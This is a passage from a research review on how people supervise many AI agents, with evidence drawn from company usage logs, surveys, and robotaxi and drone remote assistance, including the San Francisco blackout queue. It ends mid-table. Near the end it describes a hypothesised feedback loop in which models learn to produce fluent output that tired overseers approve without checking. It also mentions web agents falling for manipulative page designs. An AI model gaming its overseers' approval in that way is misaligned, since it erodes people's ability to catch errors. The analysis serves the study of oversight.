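Controlled studies with several AI agents are still rare. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either narrow experiments with artificial checking tasks or largely conceptual arguments. Other researchers have watched developers at work without comparing conditions. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, experienced developers brought their own coding tasks to a 40-minute session.

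Tools for supervising several agents are spreading faster than controlled tests of them. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard that about 30 members of their laboratory use. One workspace has 36 projects. The dashboard updates a project's progress only when an agent submits a result with supporting files that the operator can inspect. They have planned a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table but have not yet run it.

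No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have assigned people different numbers of AI agents and counted the errors they missed, so the fan-out for AI agents (how many one person can supervise effectively) is still a guess. The ParallelPilot participants chose how many agents to run and averaged about three at peak. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that nearly 29% of OpenAI staff had run five or more at some point in the period it covers.

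A useful experiment would give each person one, two, four and eight agents in random order, plant defects that trigger no warning in some of the finished tasks, and have the person accept or reject each result. It would need to count correct tasks as well as completed ones, because errors could keep rising with the number of agents, as lost robots did in the robot game. The number of completed tasks could then keep growing after the number of correct ones had begun to fall, and an employer who counted only completed tasks would assign too many agents to each person.

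## Usage records and surveys from workplaces that run many AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents can see how many agents each user runs at once. Their logs cover far more people than any of the experiments, over much longer periods. But the logs contain little information about whether the work was correct, and nobody randomly assigned people to run more or fewer agents.

### How many agents people run at once

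*The Shift to Agentic AI* analyses usage up to June 2026 of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's own staff ran five or more at some point. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the staff figure uses a higher threshold but covers a period longer than a week.

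Both figures measure peak use, so someone who runs three agents for a few minutes counts the same as someone who runs three all week. Neither figure measures how closely the person watched the agents.

Over 28 days, 17.3% of people using OpenAI's products through an organisation's account used Codex, as did fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. If a tenth of the organisational Codex users ran three agents at once, they would make up less than 2% of all organisational users. OpenAI's own staff have no usage limits and plenty of colleagues to learn from. The researchers, who all have ties to OpenAI, say these staff don't represent a typical organisation.

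The tasks are also getting longer. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Longer tasks may give the operator more time for other agents, but their results probably take longer to check. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but presumably read no faster.

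### Six agent hours for every employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines the company's employment records, usage logs, calendars and staff surveys with 17 interviews. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, explains how the researchers calculated agent and employee hours. For agent hours, they counted only sessions that an employee started directly, plus the time of any subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. They included time spent generating text and using tools but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. For employee hours, they multiplied the number of staff by 40 hours a week.

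A ratio of six to one therefore means an average of 240 agent hours a week for each employee. It doesn't mean that each employee supervises six agents. An agent that works for an hour alongside five subagents adds six hours to the total, while its operator may deal with only one of them. Agents can also run overnight, and a few very heavy users can raise the average.

In the same logs, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck for agents' output. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Similarly, developers in the ParallelPilot interviews often overlooked agents that had stopped to ask a question.

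### Why an idle agent isn't necessarily a loss

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It often may not. Suppose an agent works for 6 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of its operator's attention. Two such agents keep the operator fully occupied, and each works half the time. With five agents, the operator still deals with one result every 6 minutes, so total output is the same, but each agent works for only 6 minutes in every 30. The share of time agents spend not working has risen from 50% to 80%.

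The 80% may partly reflect people opening more sessions than they can serve. That can be sensible because agents take unpredictable amounts of time, and running a few extra makes it more likely that a result is ready when the operator is. A waiting agent costs very little because it generates no text, so it is much cheaper to keep an agent waiting than an engineer.

Agents also sometimes wait because people are doing something else. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. If the meetings were useful, it wasn't necessarily a problem that agents waited during them.

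Waiting does harm if a customer needs the result, if other agents can't continue without it, or if the operator forgets what the task was about. The experiments on interruptions suggest that forgetting could do considerable harm in complicated work. A single percentage for idle time combines these cases with harmless ones. Employers would learn more from how long urgent requests wait and how long people take to resume each task than from the total time agents sit idle.

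### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long staff would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted the output of interactive sessions into words, at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for several departments:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
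|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading everything would take non-technical staff overall about half the working week, and it would take engineers and researchers more hours than there are in a week. At the assumed reading speed, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words.

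Nobody needs to read all of this, because much of an agent's output is likely to be routine commands and intermediate steps. But checking work can take much longer than reading it. A lawyer who goes through a contract at 250 words a minute probably isn't checking it carefully. The estimate shows that people have to choose what to read, but not how much they need to read.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each instruction set off about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take nearly ten minutes to read. A typical session had about four such rounds. An AI model that read the transcripts attributed to the person about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Given these figures, most people were evidently not supervising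 every step.

People who know the subject well seem to get more from each instruction. In sessions where the AI model rated the user an expert at the task, an instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. That may give experts longer neglect times and more time for other agents. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with experts still ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices.

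However, the AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so a session that went badly could make a competent user look like a novice. The link between expertise and success is plausible, but this method may overstate it.

### Managing agents becomes part of the job

Anthropic's staff increasingly use Claude to manage other agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and its share rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the researchers didn't measure time. They had an automated classifier read one-line summaries of 2,000 chats and decide whether each chat was about actual work or about organising agents. Organising included:

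- writing reusable instructions for Claude
- planning or reviewing work for other agents
- building dashboards and monitoring groups of agents
- documenting ways of working

A two-minute chat about a dashboard therefore counts as much as a three-hour one about a product. An hour spent reading an agent's code doesn't count, because it produces no chat. The rise from 10% to 22% is good evidence that staff are building more tools for supervision, but the share of the week they spend supervising could be higher or lower than 22%.

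Hochstein describes an agent that directs staff's attention by triaging requests from other agents. The need for triage is clear from one engineer's complaint that agents are like children who ask for help with the same urgency whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Hochstein also describes agents that staff use to review other agents' output. Staff write specifications for jobs that involve several agents and give agents performance reviews.

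If every request sounds urgent, operators have to open each one to find out what it is about. A triage agent could help by putting the most serious requests first. Hochstein cites an older argument by Klein, Woods and colleagues that automated agents need some model of what the people around them are doing. A triage agent that has access only to the requests can rank them, but it can't detect that an engineer is halfway through a delicate change and should be interrupted only for the most urgent ones. It can also rank a serious request too low, and the operator may never notice it.

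### Whether the extra work was any good

Engineers at Anthropic submitted 5.1 times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. To find out how much agents contributed, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Their method controls for lasting differences between engineers and for anything that affected everyone in the same month. Engineers added much more code after they adopted agents.

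The engineers chose when to start using agents, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. An engineer might start because a big project is beginning, and would then have written more code that month even without agents.

To check quality, the researchers compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. They found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed the two kinds of code. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but somebody has to notice a defect before deleting it, and people in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment missed most of the silent defects.

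Engineers may also give agents the easier jobs. Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports that engineers tended to delegate work that was easy to verify or didn't matter much. If they still do, agents could perform worse than engineers on comparable work even if both groups' work is deleted at the same rate.

Outside researchers have questioned the motives and framing of the 2026 study. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, notes that Anthropic might go public as soon as November 2026. Park adds that outsiders can't reproduce the results because Anthropic published only totals and charts. Park also points out that the company tripled in size within a year. Rapid growth changes who works there and what they do, which makes simple comparisons over time unreliable.

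Anthropic sells AI agents, and calling human attention the bottleneck is also an argument for letting those agents do more without asking. None of this makes the figures false. The count of agent hours, which comes from logs and has a clear definition, is fairly safe from this objection. There is more room for bias in the claim that the waiting holds the company back, because it depends on how much the delayed work was worth.

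### From approving steps to stepping in

People's habits change as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study of Claude Code and other agents, compares users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times. (A turn is the work that follows one instruction.)

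Experienced users seem to approve fewer steps in advance and stop the agent more often when they dislike what it is doing. In the terms used for drones, this is a shift from management by consent towards management by exception. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses instead that they don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption.

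The change in settings may explain part of the increase in interruptions. People who approve every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have less reason to interrupt than people who have switched approvals off and can only intervene by interrupting. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean closer supervision.

The most experienced users are unusual. The figures on approvals cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad experience with it probably stopped long before reaching that many. Some of the apparent change with experience could therefore be a difference between people who kept using the agent and people who stopped.

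Claude Code also limits how far it goes alone by stopping to ask for clarification, which it does twice as often as people interrupt it, according to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode*. For someone running several agents, a useful question is less demanding than an interruption because the operator doesn't have to be watching when the problem arises, though the question still has to reach them in time.

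*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the study recommends policymakers make intervention possible instead of imposing rigid controls. This argument is strongest when a person watches one agent do something reversible. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and an operator with four agents can't watch them all at once, even when their turns are short.

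Stopping an agent doesn't help if it has already deleted a database. It seems sensible to let agents take actions that people can undo and to keep some independent check on those they can't. That check needn't be a person clicking "approve", since the paid testers in Anthropic's own experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. The usage logs can't show whether interruptions would have caught more, because they record when people stepped in but not when they should have.

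### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

Usage logs don't record how it feels to supervise agents, so researchers have to ask the people who do it. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Several of the researchers work for the consulting firm BCG, which says the workers came from large companies (BCG, 2026).

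In the survey, 14% of people who used AI said they had experienced this fatigue at some point, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro reports that the share was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders. Some people described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

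The yes-or-no question asked whether people had ever had the experience, so a yes could mean one bad afternoon or constant exhaustion. The definition also names AI as the cause, so people had to judge for themselves whether AI had made them tired. At most about 210 people answered yes, and they were spread across many occupations, so the gap between marketing and software could be partly chance.

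Questions about strain in general are somewhat more informative. Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* reports that people whose work involved a lot of AI oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Oversight may well be tiring, but employers may also give the most AI to people with the most demanding jobs, who would be more tired than their colleagues even without it. Only a study that followed the same people as their oversight changed, or assigned oversight at random, could separate these explanations.

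What people use AI for seems to matter, as well as how much they use it. daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents* reports that people who used AI to take over repetitive tasks had 15% less burnout. This fits the idea that supervision is what tires people, though again the researchers did not assign the tasks.

The survey also found that people felt more productive with a few AI tools, but less productive with more than three. This doesn't translate into a limit on agents, because a developer can run ten agents in one tool, or use four tools that each need attention once a day. People's sense of their own productivity is also unreliable. Anthropic's 2025 survey cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

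That survey, of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers in August 2025, found that more than half could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, while others may have allowed for a light check. Models have improved much since then. Still, the survey result is compatible with agents working six hours for every employee hour a year later, because an agent can work for hours on something that a person still has to check.

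### Attention that the logs leave out

Some of that checking falls on people who never started an agent. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), highlights a habit that interviewees called the "Claude grenade". A heavy user sends colleagues something long that Claude wrote, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team, and leaves them to work out what it means. One exasperated colleague said in a group chat that they wouldn't read the others' AI emails.

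The interviews can't show how common this is, and companies that use Claude may differ from those that have rejected it. But the time involved could easily be large. If someone takes 10 seconds to forward a document and ten colleagues each spend 10 minutes on it, that adds up to more than an hour and a half of their time, but it would appear in the sender's usage log as one quick and productive session.

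## Remote supervision of driverless cars and drones

Companies that run driverless cars already spread each operator's attention over dozens of vehicles. If a removal van half blocks a street and a robotaxi's software can't determine whether to wait or go round, the car sends a request to a free operator in a shared pool. The operator looks at the scene and approves the car's plan or suggests another path. The car follows the suggestion if its sensors show that the path is safe, and the operator returns to the pool. The industry calls this remote assistance.

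In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote supervision. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give advice, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, gave a similar account, saying that its cars keep control while they wait and resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

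Waymo stresses that its staff don't watch the cars between requests for help. They avoid long, uneventful monitoring, during which attention lapses, but they also won't notice when a car makes a mistake without registering uncertainty.

In remote driving, the operator steers the car. Tesla wrote in its letter that its staff can do this as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Delay matters much more when steering than when giving advice. If pictures take a quarter of a second to reach the operator and commands take as long to return, a car at 10 miles an hour travels about 2.2 metres before it responds to what the operator sees. At 30 miles an hour, it travels 6.7 metres.

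The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, compares these delays:

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for clearing a traffic lane, so far used only in training | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
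| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |

These are only transmission delays. Waymo says the average time from a request to an answer, including the time the person spends thinking, is "a matter of seconds". None of the seven companies would say how often its staff help.

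### How many cars each person covers

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles as of 17 February 2026. That is about 43 cars per person, but staff don't each supervise a fixed group of cars, because requests go to anyone free who has the right certification. Some of the cars are presumably parked or charging, and the 70 staff include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police.

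Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave about 400,000 rides a week. If the staff were never idle, each ride would get an average of 106 seconds of human attention. The real figure must be lower, because staff with no idle time couldn't keep answering within seconds. But even 20 seconds per ride would allow several short questions, so these figures don't show that requests are rare.

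The fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports roughly 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 people on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves, but it treats the request rate as a trade secret.

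Chinese companies advertise to investors how many vehicles each remote assistant supervises. WeRide (2026) reported in March that it had gone from one assistant per 10 vehicles in 2024 to one per 40. It had more than 1,800 robotaxis by the end of July, according to KrASIA's *WeRide’s two growth drivers accelerate as global robotaxi expansion gathers pace*. At one assistant per 40 vehicles, it would need about 45 people on duty if every car were on the road. Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026) reports that Pony.ai went from one assistant per 20 vehicles to one per 30.

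These ratios may not measure the same thing as Waymo's. The *PONY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* gives 30 as the number of vehicles one assistant "will be capable of monitoring", which could be more than anyone covers on an ordinary shift. Companies also have a reason to choose a flattering definition, because a high ratio suggests low labour costs. Without knowing how often the cars request help and how long they wait for it, an outsider can't tell whether 1:40 reflects better cars or slower answers.

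### Working in the pool

According to their letters to Markey, the companies manage attention partly through working conditions. Tesla's staff can't connect to a car at will, because software assigns each request. Waymo's staff can log out when tired, and the software immediately stops sending them work. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. The letters give no error rates, so they don't show whether people on 12-hour shifts make more mistakes.

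Having software assign questions to operators works fairly well when the questions are short and self-contained. But an operator who has never seen a car before must first work out its situation, as people probably did when software chose their next simulated robot. The car therefore needs to send enough of the scene with its question. Waymo judges its staff on handling time as well as correctness, which may tempt some to answer before they understand a difficult scene.

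### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but requests for confirmation surged and created a backlog. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. As the blackout continued into the evening, requests increasingly overloaded the people answering them,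 and some cars stayed at junctions because answers were slow.

Waymo's cars may resolve most of their questions without human help, but some evidently would not cross these junctions until a person answered. This was in effect management by consent, in which a system needs a person's approval before it acts, and the people who could approve were busy.

During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each, according to company data for the state regulator cited by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars. Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than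 once.

SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. In January, a Waymo representative had told the state regulator only that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

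The city also has evidence that Waymo couldn't keep up. Its emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. But that hotline is separate from the queue for help requests from the cars. Waymo's account of the surge fits what people saw on the streets, though the company hasn't published how many requests came in, how long each waited or how many people were on duty that evening. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

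### Why a large pool can still fail

A small calculation shows how a pool with plenty of spare capacity can fail in this way. It uses Waymo's approximate figures of 3,000 cars, 70 staff and 800 affected cars. The other figures are invented because Waymo keeps the real rates secret. Suppose each car normally sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 people busy on average.

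If the cars request help independently, the number of busy people varies around an average of 25 with a standard deviation of √25 = 5. A pool of 70 is nine standard deviations above that average, so it would practically never run out. A manager who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that 40 people would be enough.

Suppose 800 of the cars reach dark traffic signals at the same moment and all request confirmation. The other 2,200 still send about 37 requests a minute, which occupies 18 people. The remaining 52 people can answer 104 requests a minute, so the last of the 800 cars waits nearly eight minutes for an answer.

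That car soon reaches another dark signal. If each car asks for help again after two minutes of driving, the pool never catches up. At 104 answers a minute for 800 cars, each car gets one answer every 7.7 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving and half a minute getting its answer, so it waits in the queue for more than five minutes each time it asks.

To remove the queue by hiring, Waymo would need about 180 people on duty, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. If the cars instead requested help at only one signal in five, they would drive for about 10 minutes between requests, and the existing 52 people could keep up. The real pool probably had less capacity than this example suggests, because not everyone is certified to handle every kind of request.

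### What Waymo changed

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests for human confirmation. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This removes the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check. The change is worthwhile if the checks rarely altered what the cars did, but only Waymo knows how often they did.

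By the March hearing, Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training and created a triage system for operational problems. Triage can get an ambulance's path cleared sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total time needed to answer 800 equally urgent questions. Waymo wouldn't tell the city its ratio of staff to cars or when it would have more capacity for emergencies.

Companies can reduce the demand on remote staff by limiting the number of cars in service. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or pass requests to another centre. Waymo eventually suspended its service during the power cut. It let trips continue at first so that passengers could reach their destinations, but every car still driving could send more requests to remote staff.

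Answering the cars one at a time may also be the wrong way to clear a jam. In a published comment, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Most scheduling models would treat each car as independent, which makes that difficult.

The update for power cuts doesn't prepare the fleet for every event that could affect hundreds of cars at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that Waymo would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could block roads and damage phone networks as well as knock out traffic lights, so cars might need help more often but have more trouble requesting it. A company could test for this by simulating a surge of requests from a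 whole district and measuring how long the queue gets.

### Wrong advice and near misses

Remote assistants can answer quickly and still be wrong. According to Markey's office, a National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

All seven companies say that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That is believable when a car's sensors contradict the advice, for example by detecting a cyclist in the suggested path, but less so when the car has requested help because it can't interpret what its sensors detect. A car that can't determine whether a sign applies to it has little basis for rejecting a confident wrong answer.

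Markey's office suggests that transmission delay or the lack of a US driving licence may have contributed to the school bus incident, but it offers no evidence for either. One incident is also too little evidence to estimate how often advice is wrong. Motional says in its letter that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss at the company. Waymo and May Mobility declined to describe such events, saying the information is confidential.

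Laboratory studies measure operators' mistakes better than fleet records do, because the researchers know the right answer to every question. In a fleet, an operator can give a bad answer that happens to do no harm, and nobody outside the company will hear about it. Even the public count of stoppages leaves out any under two minutes. But no experiment with a few dozen participants would have shown what happens when hundreds of cars need help from the same 70 people at once.

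The companies could fill much of this gap from records they already keep. Waymo logs every interaction and checks samples of its staff's answers for correctness. It could publish the share of answers that were wrong, how often cars rejected advice, and how long cars waited in the slowest 1% of requests. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and says he is working on legislation, according to a statement from his office.

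### How many drones one pilot may fly

Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) basic rule for small commercial drones since 2016, allows a pilot to fly only one at a time. The FAA can waive this limit, so the number a pilot may supervise depends on the approval the FAA has given the company. Delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline use drones that fly planned routes by themselves, with a remote pilot overseeing several at once.

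In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The rules would make the company mainly responsible, instead of an individual pilot. A delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 aircraft active at a time. This limit applies to the fleet, so it doesn't show how many aircraft one person can safely supervise.

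Researchers at NASA and elsewhere also study arrangements they call m:N, in which m operators share N aircraft. Sharing can shorten waits. Suppose two operators are each busy 70% of the time and take 30 seconds per request on average. If each handles only their own aircraft, a request waits an average of 70 seconds under standard queueing assumptions. If either operator can take any request, the average wait falls to 29 seconds.

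The calculation assumes that an operator can handle an unfamiliar aircraft as quickly as a familiar one, and that requests arrive independently. The second assumption fails in a sudden storm, when every aircraft in the area may need a decision at once. A car can often wait at the roadside, but a drone keeps using its battery while it waits, so each drone needs a safe place to land if the operator doesn't respond.

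## Dividing the work between people and systems

When a stuck Waymo car gets help, software makes the request and chooses who responds, a person suggests a path, and the car can reject the suggestion. The job therefore has no single level of automation, and designers have to decide how much to automate each part.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. They would judge a design mainly by its effects on the people who use it, and then by its reliability and the harm its wrong decisions could do.

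The table also covers who may interrupt whom and who can stop a system, which are questions of authority that the stages leave out. Its example is a developer supervising six AI agents that are updating an online shop's software. One agent has found 4,000 customer accounts that look like duplicates and proposes to delete them.

| Decision | Stage | What software does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
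| Noticing a problem | Acquiring information | Collects errors, test results and a log of every action | Reads a random sample of work that raised no alarm |
| Ordering the queue | Analysing information | Ranks requests by the harm of waiting and groups those with one cause | Follows the ranking or opens another request first |
| Choosing the action | Selecting an action | Chooses when the shop can undo the result, and otherwise lists options | Decides whether to delete the accounts |
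| Carrying it out | Carrying out an action | Makes a backup, then runs the command | Checks the result of any deletion |
| Interrupting | None | Interrupts at once only if harm would come before the next break | May interrupt any agent at any time |
| Stopping | None | Blocks forbidden actions and pauses agents that exceed their budget | Can pause one agent or all six, and alone can restart them |

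This is one reasonable division among many. It lets the developer decide the order of the queue because operators in the robot experiments preferred recommended tasks to assigned ones and did about as well with them. It also makes stopping easier than restarting, because an unnecessary pause usually wastes a few minutes, while failing to pause when needed could mean losing the accounts.

Dividing the power to interrupt between the person and the agent is harder. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines agents that use websites on a person's behalf and can fall for manipulative designs. Repeated confirmations placed a heavy burden on people when the agent always had to start the handover, but leaving this to the person means they must notice the trick themselves. The study recommends that each confirmation show what the agent inspected, so the person has something to judge. For the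 duplicate accounts, that would mean showing which details matched and a few of the least certain pairs.

Real work doesn't divide neatly into these stages. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. For example, developers often find one fault while fixing another, so a developer who hands the fixing to an agent may miss some of the faults they would have noticed. The table is useful for checking that somebody has each power, but not for predicting how well they will use it.

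### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described what happens to people who keep only the tasks that designers couldn't automate. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watched automatic controls and took over when they failed.

She first argues that an experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but loses this skill without practice. After months of monitoring, the same person may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own overcorrection. They also take over mostly when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

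Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it mainly by using it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on monitoring by people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. The same could happen in software. Someone who spent ten years writing payment code can probably take over an agent's half-finished payment code, but a new employee who has only supervised agents may not be able to.

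Operators also need to know the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who has to act immediately when automation fails does not have that time.

Earlier experiments in which people easily took back a simulated flying task after ten minutes of automation are weak evidence against her argument, because that is too short a time to lose a skill. But she gives few measurements of how fast skills fade, and the rate surely differs between steering a process by hand and reviewing a program.

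Another of Bainbridge's ironies is that if a company installs software because it makes better decisions than people do, a person can't reliably check each decision, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. She calls this an impossible task. It is less of a problem when checking is easier than doing. For example, a developer who could never have found a bug in a shop's tax calculation can still confirm that the shop now charges the right tax. A design choice is harder to check if its consequences won't appear for a year.

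Some of her remedies would suit AI agents well. Operators could do the work by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Training should teach general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Automation should fail obviously, because controls that quietly compensate for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to contain. She also thinks software that people must monitor in detail should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient, though few companies would slow their agents down that much.

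Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. One reason to keep a person despite that expense is that people can do things nobody planned for, which matters most in the cases the automation can't handle. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to her paper, calls this human variability an indispensable asset.

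### A person approves every consequential action

The most cautious position is to require management by consent for anything that could do serious harm. The best argument for it is that some mistakes are permanent. If the 4,000 accounts turn out to belong to different people, a review after the deletion is too late. Advance testing can't replace this check, because agents may combine their tools in ways that nobody tested.

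The main objection is that people stop reading what they approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society go further. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise it requires, and that the present design of agents makes this worse.

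They also describe how the damage could spread to the agents. Developers often train and evaluate AI models on signals such as users' approval. If a tired overseer approves a fluent, confident summary without checking it, and training counts that approval as success, later models will produce more summaries that are easy to approve without checking. Overseers will then have even less to catch their attention.

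This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened; they present it only as a possibility. Their evidence that oversight erodes skill is also indirect. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which differs from reviewing an agent's work. There is much stronger evidence that people approve too readily than that approving harms them permanently.

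They keep human oversight and propose six groups of remedies for its weaknesses. They raise the danger of surveillance themselves, but the drawbacks in the table are mostly practical problems an employer would face.

| Group | Example | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records a decision before seeing the agent's | Every review takes longer |
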